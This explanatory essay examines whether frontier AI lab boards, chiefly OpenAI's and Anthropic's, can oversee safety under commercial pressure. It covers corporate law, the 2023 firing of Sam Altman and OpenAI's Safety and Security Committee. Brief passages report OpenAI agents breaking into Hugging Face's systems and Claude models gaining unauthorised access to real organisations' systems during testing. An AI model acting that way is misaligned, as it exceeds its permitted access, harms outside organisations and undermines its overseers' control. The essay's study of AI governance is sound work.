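# Can a frontier AI lab's board oversee safety under commercial pressure, and what can legislation change?

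## What a board can do about safety, and what pushes against it

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, do little else. Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) run labs inside larger businesses. Each of these companies has a board of directors, which is legally in charge and can appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Boards in many industries have to see that a product is safe, but the danger that these companies themselves describe is unusually large. Anthropic told prospective investors in 2026 that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to the Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Its directors may one day have to hold back the product that those investors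 are paying for.

A board meets a few times a year to choose the chief executive and approve budgets, acquisitions and large financings, but it does not run the company day to day. Few safety decisions reach it early. Managers and staff decide which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a release may be the last of hundreds of such decisions, and the earlier ones can make it almost inevitable. Directors who first hear of a model when it is ready to ship must approve or reject it after the company has already spent the money to build it.

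Labs set out part of this process in a safety framework, which is a published set of rules for which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards each level requires. Anthropic updated its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in August 2026, and the risks it covers include cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems and loss of human control, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*. A framework is the company's own promise, and it may not specify who enforces it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored frameworks item by item, gave one company 0% for oversight by any body besides the board because its policy mentioned none.

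### What directors know, and from whom

Directors depend on managers for nearly everything they know about a model. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, traced the route a warning would have taken at OpenAI in October 2024. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to send a case to the company's leaders and the board, and what to recommend. The leaders then chose a response, which the board could veto or replace. But the chief executive appointed the group's members after at most consulting the board, so the board relied on those appointees for the facts it needed to check the chief executive. Nothing in OpenAI's safety framework protected the group or the testers from dismissal, and if the testers saw a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend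 doing nothing.

Caputo proposes protecting these people the way American law protects independent agencies. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, funds itself with interest from its own securities, so it does not depend on Congress for money. Its leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president can remove them only for cause. A lab could follow this model by having its board ratify appointments to the safety group, protecting members from removal, paying them from a fund that does not depend on the company's growth, and having them report directly to the board.

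Caputo concedes that the proposal would add friction and take resources from other work, and that American courts have turned against independent agencies for much the same reasons. The proposal would keep a board better informed, but it would do little to help a board that others can replace, because the safety staff would depend on the board for protection and would probably lose it if the board was replaced.

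### Four steps of oversight

Even with good information, a board can oversee safety only if its directors notice a problem, judge how serious it is, have the power to act on it, and keep that power after they use it.

Safety incidents go unnoticed when nobody looks for them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. Anthropic then scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations. Until the scan, the evidence was in Anthropic's records, but no director would have known to ask for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount both episodes.

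People can see warning signs and still misjudge them. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If engineers with full access needed two months, a director with a briefing paper is unlikely to do better. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) argues that outside directors with no financial stake may have better motives than the founders and still know less about the product.

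Some people see a danger but lack the power to act on it. Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. He moved to Anthropic.

The last step is the hardest to secure, as Ben & Jerry's shows. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Unilever overrode the board in 2022 and gave the licensee the permanent right to sell in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's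 Risk*, call this "double trouble", since the directors harmed investors and also brought about the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's first board, most of whose members lost their seats after they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. Two companies are a small sample, and the Ben & Jerry's dispute had nothing to do with product safety. Still, neither board was too timid, which is what critics of such boards had mostly worried about.

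### Whom directors serve

How far directors may put safety ahead of profit depends partly on the company's legal form. In an ordinary American corporation, shareholders elect the board. Under the law of Delaware, where most large listed companies are incorporated, directors may consider other people's interests only to the extent that this benefits shareholders financially, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The rule still leaves directors some room, because courts seldom second-guess a decision made with care and without a conflict of interest. Weiss argues that a board can defend costly safety measures if it can plausibly say that they pay in the long run.

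A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. Typically, only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. A nonprofit can also control a business that has investors. Since October 2025, for example, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed every director of the company that sells ChatGPT. Those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, on questions of safety and security, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*.

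That company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a for-profit form that Delaware created in 2013. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The statute does not set how much weight each interest gets. Directors meet their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". At least every two years, the company must report to its shareholders on its progress, measured against standards that the board adopts. The statute does not require an outside audit.

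Directors of a PBC owe no duty to the people its public benefit is meant to serve. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against that benefit, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At the $2 trillion valuation Anthropic sought in September 2026, one millionth of the company would suffice. But shareholders have little reason to sue a board for favoring profit.

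In July 2026 a Delaware court ruled for the first time on what directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) owe shareholders when control of the company changes hands. Shareholders of MPower, which lends to international students, had sued over a rescue financing that could raise two lenders' stake from about 25% to about 85%. The court held that the test it would apply to an ordinary company, whether the directors sought the best price for shareholders, does not apply to a PBC. It dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs had challenged only the search for better financial terms. They never alleged that the directors had failed to inform themselves about the other two interests a PBC board must balance, those of the people the company affects and its stated public benefit. Directors who carefully review the evidence on a model could expect similar protection whether they hold it back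 or release it.

### Where commercial pressure comes from

The law thus leaves directors considerable discretion. Weiss argues that whoever controls the money, computing power or know-how can limit that discretion without holding a board seat.

Investors provide money in rounds, so a company that will need another round has reason to please them. Venture capitalists count on one or two enormous successes to make up for many failures, which inclines them towards risk. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some stock market investors may pay less for the shares because the company is a PBC. Anthropic is less exposed to pressure from funding rounds than most young companies, because at the end of June 2026 it still held about $132 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

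Anthropic's computing contracts constrain it more tightly. It must pay around $450 billion over seven to ten years under cloud agreements, most of which it cannot cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Google is due $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion, whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Revenue varies with customers' use, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes, so if the board withdraws a model, Anthropic loses the income but must still pay its suppliers. Some of these suppliers are also competitors, such as SpaceX's AI arm. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on capacity from it, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

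Employees who hold shares have a personal financial stake in avoiding delays. In February 2024, OpenAI staff could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year before. Employees can also leave, since skilled AI developers find work easily. A founder on whom investors and staff depend has similar power over the board, because directors may be fully entitled to dismiss the founder but unable to accept the consequences.

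Rivals make each of these pressures worse. By July 2026 the heads of several labs were saying that a slowdown might be necessary, but according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), none could slow down alone without falling behind. Fried and Reiter add that if one or two companies give up a profitable line of business for their mission, the others will rush to take it. A director can therefore believe in good faith that delay would weaken the company's position without making anyone safer.

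Commercial pressure can affect safety through budgets and timetables, mostly without anyone asking the board to ignore a danger. Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026. It has also told investors that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

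### Do shares undo the mission?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) presents a general theory of these pressures, based on an idea of Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. If a listed company forgoes some profit to avoid doing harm, a bidder who plans to drop the restraint can offer shareholders a higher price. Small shareholders may dislike the harm, but each sells, knowing that a few shares will not decide the outcome. Boards anticipate this and drop the restraint themselves. Hart and Zingales call this process amoral drift. The usual remedy is to take power away from shareholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did.

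The article objects that the labs guarded against the wrong people. A startup short of cash pays in shares, so its engineers and its computing supplier come to want what shareholders want. Unlike ordinary shareholders, they can also cripple the company by withdrawing labor or computing power it cannot replace. The article calls them "superstakeholders", and its main evidence is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The nonprofit board answered to no shareholders, yet it gave way within days once the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which supplied both capital and computing power.

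The article finds no easy fix. A company could grant staff more shares when it meets safety goals, but somebody would have to measure safety, and awards that pay out after three years cannot reflect a danger that appears much later. The company could also issue debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission, but few investors with enough money would want to buy it.

One episode is thin evidence for this theory. The article says it can only speculate about what happened inside OpenAI, and the staff may have backed Altman for reasons other than money. People with shares also don't always want speed. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). But this is only weak evidence against the theory, because they wanted a slowdown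 that applied to every lab at once, so their own employers would lose little ground to rivals. The theory's premise about cash is now less convincing, since a company with $132 billion in hand could pay its engineers in money, provided they would accept it while rivals were offering shares.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that commercial success follows from safety because businesses want models they can control and understand (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). Some investors reason similarly. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road told the Los Angeles Times that misbehaving models raise doubts about whether the labs can scale at all (*Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026). That same week, OpenAI held back a new model that had done poorly in safety evaluations.

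The argument is convincing for faults that paying customers notice, but much less so for harms that would fall on people who aren't customers, or that are so rare that a lab could sell its products for years before one occurred. OpenAI and Anthropic built their unusual boards to deal with those dangers. Anthropic itself describes the returns on safety work as unclear in its prospectus.

### Pressure from inside and outside

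Pressure for caution comes from people inside and outside a lab. The insiders are staff, directors and, at Anthropic, the trustees who elect a majority of the board. They can learn of a problem early, but most depend on the company for their pay or position. The company cannot dismiss legislators, courts, regulators or the press, but they usually find out late. Delaware's courts hold directors to a duty of oversight, which requires them to set up a system for reporting central legal and safety risks and to heed its reports. Boeing's shareholders invoked this duty only after the 737 MAX crashes.

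Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor with an insider's knowledge and an outsider's independence. The supervisor would work inside the lab with an employee's access, but would be paid from a pooled fund and could not be dismissed by the chief executive. The supervisor could halt a short list of actions, such as a training run above a set size. They model the role on bank supervision, and acknowledge that the Swiss regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023 but never used its strongest power.

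Outside pressure can also favour speed. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has largely resisted binding rules on AI and sees a slowdown as a threat in itself, because it believes China would not pause.

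## OpenAI's first board and the firing of Sam Altman, 2023

In 2023 OpenAI's directors had more legal freedom to put safety ahead of profit than the directors of almost any other company with investors. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others had founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and its directors chose their own successors. Donations did not cover the cost of what they wanted to build, so in 2019 the board moved the staff and the business into a for-profit subsidiary, in which Microsoft invested $1 billion. Investors and employees could receive profits only up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and the rest would go to the nonprofit (Fried and Reiter). Microsoft eventually held 49% of the subsidiary and committed up to $13 billion.

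Investors received no votes on the board for that money. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary, and their only obligation appeared to be to the mission of building artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than humans) that is safe and benefits everyone. OpenAI warned each investor that it would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". The independent directors held no shares in OpenAI, according to the company's statement announcing Altman's dismissal (OpenAI, 2023).

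### Five days in November

Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Altman was OpenAI's chief executive, Brockman chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

Sutskever had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but he waited until a run of departures left a majority of the board "not obviously friendly with Sam". He described this under oath in October 2025, and a forum user later posted part of his testimony as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. When the independent directors asked him for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it by disappearing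 email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

Four of the six directors, Sutskever and the three independents, dismissed Altman at noon on Friday 17 November in a video call that Brockman did not attend. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice.

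Microsoft publicly promised to work with Murati while privately pressing the board to bring Altman back. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, campaigned with other investors for his return. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would not survive without Altman, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, argued that it could not be their duty to let the company fail. One director answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that the director was Toner, that she had put it even more directly, and that he disagreed with her.

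That same weekend, by Sutskever's account, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He was the only director who opposed the idea. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. If his memory is right, within two days of firing Altman the directors were considering handing the company to a rival, which suggests that they had not planned far beyond the firing.

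On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who was trying to get Altman reinstated, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear then threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues for a new research team. On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

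On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

It is uncertain how far money motivated the staff. A pending sale of employees' shares was unlikely to survive the company's collapse. It went ahead in February 2024 at the $80 billion valuation. Sutskever, who also owned shares, testified that he had not worried about losing them. At the trial he said he had signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. Murati had feared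 the company "completely blowing up", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. But employees would have had reason to sign whether they wanted to save the company or their shares, and the accounts of two senior people don't establish the motives of the other 700. Whatever their motives, the employees prevailed over the directors without having any legal power over them.

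### What the directors had not been told

Early press accounts attributed the dismissal to a dispute between people who wanted to release products quickly and people who feared the consequences. Musk's lawsuit later produced better evidence because its witnesses testified under oath. Musk, who had left the board in 2018, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit's mission. After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, a jury rejected his claims on 18 May 2026 because he had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury was advisory, but the judge agreed with it and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Altman had misled his directors.

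Toner testified that she found out about ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed" (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) presents this as one example of a wider pattern of secrecy that she described to the jury. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so her evidence against Altman calls for some caution, but it agrees with Toner's. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT, which became its main product, as a research preview, and its managers may not have thought the launch important enough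 for the board.

The testimony about safety reviews is more serious, but it may rest on a single witness. OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board that reviewed models before release. Murati testified that Altman falsely told her the legal team had decided a new model did not need this review, according to AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*. McCauley gave similar evidence about GPT-4 Turbo and its launch in India, according to Sarkari Forms. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* instead refers to GPT-4, and lists its deployment in India among the warning signs that led to the firing.

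Sutskever's memo also contained the accusation about the legal team, but he had heard it from Murati, who also gave him most or all of his screenshots. McCauley was one of the three directors who received the memo. Sutskever never asked Kwon, whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever, he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review.

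Toner testified that no single event caused the dismissal and described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She had been more specific in a 2024 podcast, where she was not under oath. She said then that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. A transcript of her remarks appears in *Helen Toner, ex-OpenAI board member, we learned about ChatGPT*. Altman told the jury that he disagreed with testimony that portrayed him as dishonest.

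The directors had grounds to think that they were missing important facts, but they did little to find them out. Sutskever's memo named people the board might want to talk to. He did not speak to them himself because it "didn't occur" to him, and he recalled no discussion among the directors about doing so. He later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had come to think that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". The directors could have hired outside lawyers to question those people before firing Altman. Their successors hired outside lawyers three weeks after the firing.

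### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the new board asked the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dismissal. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, their advisers, executives and other witnesses. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary a few paragraphs long. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted that OpenAI did not publish the report itself. The interviews and most of the documents have also stayed private.

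According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. They had also acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns. They expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale found that a loss of trust between the board and Altman had led to the decision, not concerns about product safety or security, the speed of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. It also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

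They also concluded that the directors had dismissed Altman because they believed he had not been candid with them, as the board's announcement of 17 November had stated. OpenAI's summary contains no finding on whether that belief was correct. It rules out statements to investors, customers and business partners as a cause of the dismissal, but does not mention statements to the board, which were the subject of the directors' complaint. Toner and McCauley responded that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman* (2024).

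Two months later, former directors Toner and McCauley (2024) wrote in The Economist (*AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*) that they had joined OpenAI hoping its structure could be a blueprint for responsible AI development. Their experience there convinced them that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and they called on governments to regulate. Taylor and Summers replied that the WilmerHale review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman.

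The reply does not fully answer the complaint, because the board could have been unable to oversee safety even if Taylor and Summers are right that no dangerous product forced it to act. Directors who do not fear any particular model may still dismiss a chief executive because they cannot rely on what he tells them about the company's models. If Murati's testimony is true, a false statement about legal advice could have let a model skip its safety review, and the directors would have had no way of knowing.

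Toner and McCauley's conclusion also goes further than their evidence. A chief executive can withhold information from directors even at a charity with no investors, and little in the testimony connects the board's poor information with the pursuit of profit. The profit motive is much easier to see in the five days after the dismissal, when Microsoft and the other investors worked to reverse it. The full WilmerHale report might show whether the lawyers tested the directors' specific accusations and, if so, what they found.

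### Too little power or too much

Critics mostly worry that the directors of a company like OpenAI will do too little under commercial pressure. Fried and Reiter argue that such directors may also do too much. Nobody with money at stake can replace them. Nor can a company reward them for serving the mission well, since a benefit to humanity is too open-ended to measure. They may therefore take risks with the whole company that an ordinary board would avoid, and damage the mission too. Fried and Reiter find that this happened at both of the companies whose investors had no way to remove such directors, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. (Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

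The comparison with Ben & Jerry's holds only loosely for investors. Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion in market value in the months after the Ben & Jerry's board announced its boycott, according to Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, and Unilever's chief executive resigned. OpenAI's directors brought its investors close to losing everything but did them little visible harm in the end, since the company was worth $80 billion three months later and $852 billion by May 2026.

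The claim about the mission is harder to test. Fried told Gioino that the directors did not trust Altman to lead a safe OpenAI, and that Altman is still there while they and leading safety-minded researchers have left. Fried and Reiter count Sutskever and Murati, who both founded competing companies, among those researchers. But Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. He still owned shares in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers, which is a reason to discount his answer somewhat. Murati had worked for Altman's return, so it is odd to treat her later departure as a loss caused by the board's defeat. Jan Leike's departure fits the argument better, because he complained about "shiny products" when he resigned in May 2024.

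Nobody can know how safe OpenAI would have been if the directors, who were already badly informed, had left Altman in place. Fried and Reiter write only that the company "may well" have become less safe. They add that the outcome was the same whatever the directors' motives were. That seems right, because if the directors wanted a chief executive who would accept their oversight, they failed completely, whether or not they had a particular danger in mind. The new board did set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and strengthen the conflict-of-interest policy, which might help future boards learn more.

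Fried and Reiter doubt that directors who answered to investors would have caused either crisis. Such directors would at least have called Microsoft earlier. But WilmerHale and Sutskever described haste, inexperience and unchecked evidence, which are faults that any board can have and that a nonprofit board can avoid. Directors with first-hand evidence could have shown it to Shear, whom they had chosen, and to the employees who were deciding whether to sign. The directors might still have lost, but the staff would have had evidence to weigh against Altman's return.

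Ben & Jerry's directors also lasted longer than OpenAI's, who held out for five days despite having full control of their company. The Ben & Jerry's directors had limited powers and no control over the company's money or personnel, yet most of them kept their seats for more than four years after the boycott announcement. They lost their seats only when the brand's new owner, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, imposed a retroactive nine-year term limit that disqualified the chair and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the owner's code of conduct, and former directors have gone to court over the changes.

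The most likely reason for the difference is that Unilever could keep selling ice cream during a dispute with a few directors, while OpenAI would have had almost nothing left if its staff had moved to Microsoft. Both criticisms of such boards apply to OpenAI's, which had enough legal power to put the whole company at risk but too little support inside it to survive the result.

Fried and Reiter expect any future company that installs directors of this kind to let investors remove them, as Anthropic does. They acknowledge that directors who fear removal will make fewer reckless decisions but will also be slower to make a costly decision that safety requires. Gioino reports that Sutskever and Murati, who saw the events of 2023 from inside OpenAI, did not install such directors at their own companies.

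## OpenAI's new board and its Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's new board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after Altman's return, and made Altman a member. Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The remaining members were five employees: the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Altman and people who worked for him held six of the nine places. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was to review OpenAI's safeguards within 90 days, according to OpenAI (2024). Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the committee in June.

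After the review, the board reorganized the committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced in September that Zico Kolter, director of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, would chair it, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Altman, Taylor and the employees were no longer listed. Together with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until OpenAI had addressed safety concerns. The board set out the committee's exact powers in a resolution of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI had still not published two years later.

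In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have left the committee with little to oversee. A public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would hold a minority of the shares and give money to health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, could intervene because they supervise charities on the public's behalf. Delaware's Kathy Jennings and California's Rob Bonta pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In October 2025 both agreed not to oppose a revised plan if OpenAI met certain conditions, which California set out in a signed memorandum and Delaware in a formal statement. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*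 (2025), by a group of lawyers and a former OpenAI employee, counts 20 concessions in these agreements.

### Only the mission

The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI requires the company's charter to say that directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. This unusual rule binds both the Safety and Security Committee and the company's board. On all other matters, including lobbying, the company's directors balance profit against other interests, as the directors of any public benefit corporation do.

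Such a rule stops a director from arguing that a delay would cost shareholders billions, but the director can still argue that without the revenue OpenAI would fall behind a less careful rival, leaving humanity worse off. That second argument is about the mission, and it may be correct. Someone reading the minutes could not easily tell which concern decided the vote.

The rule also depends on what the mission is, and critics say that OpenAI has taken safety out of it. OpenAI's tax filing for 2023 gave its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity". The filing for 2024, which became public in November 2025, dropped the word "safely", as The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* reported. Fortune (2026) counted six wording changes in nine filings. *OpenAI Report Card*, which graded the company a year after the agreements, also says that safety was removed from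 the nonprofit's mission. The report card is probably by EyesOnOpenAI, which the Economic Security Project describes as a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups, because it refers to a letter to Bonta as its own and the coalition has repeatedly petitioned him about OpenAI.

The directors' legal duty comes from another document, the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and the California memorandum keeps the mission stated there in force. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a November 2025 podcast episode, the host reads out the certificate's 2020 text, which gives the purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". The certificate adds that the corporation "may" support efforts to develop and distribute the technology safely. OpenAI therefore changed how it describes itself to the tax authorities but not the binding text. That text only permits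 work on safety, so directors have to infer that unsafe AGI would not benefit humanity, though few would dispute that inference.

OpenAI's charter, a separate statement of principles, promises that if a careful project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. 80,000 Hours describes this promise as still binding, but the memorandum requires only that the company publish the charter, which describes the principles it will use to carry out the mission. Not For Private Gain points out that the promise is not in the company's own certificate of incorporation, where it would need to be to bind the company legally.

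### The power to stop a release

The committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Managers write those thresholds in advance and may fail to foresee a danger, so a committee that could only enforce them would be much weaker.

It is less clear whether the committee can stop a training run or an internal test. The memorandum gives the committee oversight of "model development and deployment", which seems to include both, but the strongest measure it mentions is halting a release. Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours episode, guessed that the committee could probably prevent dangerous training too. This matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during testing.

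A contract between the Foundation and the company is supposed to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI had to send the contract to California's attorney general but has not published it. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped write Not For Private Gain's reports, told 80,000 Hours that the committee can arguably decide for itself what counts as a safety question. If so, its reach is very wide, but if managers decide, the committee may never hear of the cases it would most want to stop.

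### Who can dismiss the directors

Before the restructuring, the nonprofit's directors could order the business to do anything. The Foundation now has its powers over safety and a special class of shares (Class N) that gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a right to remove them. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the Foundation could sell its whole stake and still appoint every director. Fortune confused ownership with the right to choose the board when it wrote that the nonprofit "ceded 74% control" because it kept 26% of the stock.

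Stockholders other than the Foundation cannot appoint directors, but they can help remove them. Not For Private Gain reports that the company's certificate lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to one third of the board in any 12 months. As long as the Foundation votes a 26% stake against a removal, its opponents need about 90% of all the other shares, which they are unlikely to get except in a crisis. But the Foundation may have to sell shares to pay for its charitable work. Each sale would make removals easier, though the Foundation would keep its right to appoint directors.

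The Foundation's directors can also give up the Class N shares. They would have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, but the memorandum does not require the attorney general's consent.

### What the attorneys general can do

If OpenAI breaks the memorandum, Bonta can take it to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Jennings can also sue the nonprofit's directors for neglecting their duty to the mission. Not For Private Gain argues that, in principle, this power extends to a committee that releases a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Bonta's office is entitled to meet members of one of the Foundation's board committees twice a year and senior company managers every quarter. It may hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine a change of control or a change to the company's mission.

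The memorandum gives an attorney general no veto over a model and no advance notice of its launch, and it sets no fixed penalty for a breach. In court, the state would have to show that the directors had failed in their duty, which would be difficult if a committee had heard the evidence and written down its reasons. Wiblin doubted that judges could assess such a case before anything had gone wrong. Whitmer answered that Delaware's courts are used to difficult corporate disputes.

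Stockholders could also sue, and Whitmer thinks the mission-only rule would help them, because directors could no longer defend a decision by saying they had balanced safety against profit. But while OpenAI remains private, stockholders need a 2% stake to sue, which is worth about $17 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation.

The attorneys general have said they will act. Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", and Bonta's office is investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. But California also has some reason to settle a dispute quietly, because it benefits from OpenAI's growth and may want to keep a large employer. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists a commitment to remain in the state alongside the promise to put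 safety first.

### What the committee can find out

Until September 2026, Kolter was the only AI researcher on the committee. Nakasone knows cybersecurity, Seligman is a lawyer, and D'Angelo runs a technology company and has known OpenAI for years. Whitmer called the members a good team for a very difficult job, but he worried about whether they had enough time. He described them as four volunteers with other work to do, overseeing a company with thousands of employees.

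Managers supply most of what the committee's members know. Company leaders brief them on the safety tests of major models, and representatives of the safety teams meet them regularly. The memorandum lets the committee's chair attend every meeting of the company's board and receive whatever safety information that board receives. This is useful only if the company's board is well informed. In 2022, board member Helen Toner learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and a committee chair with the same right would have learned no sooner.

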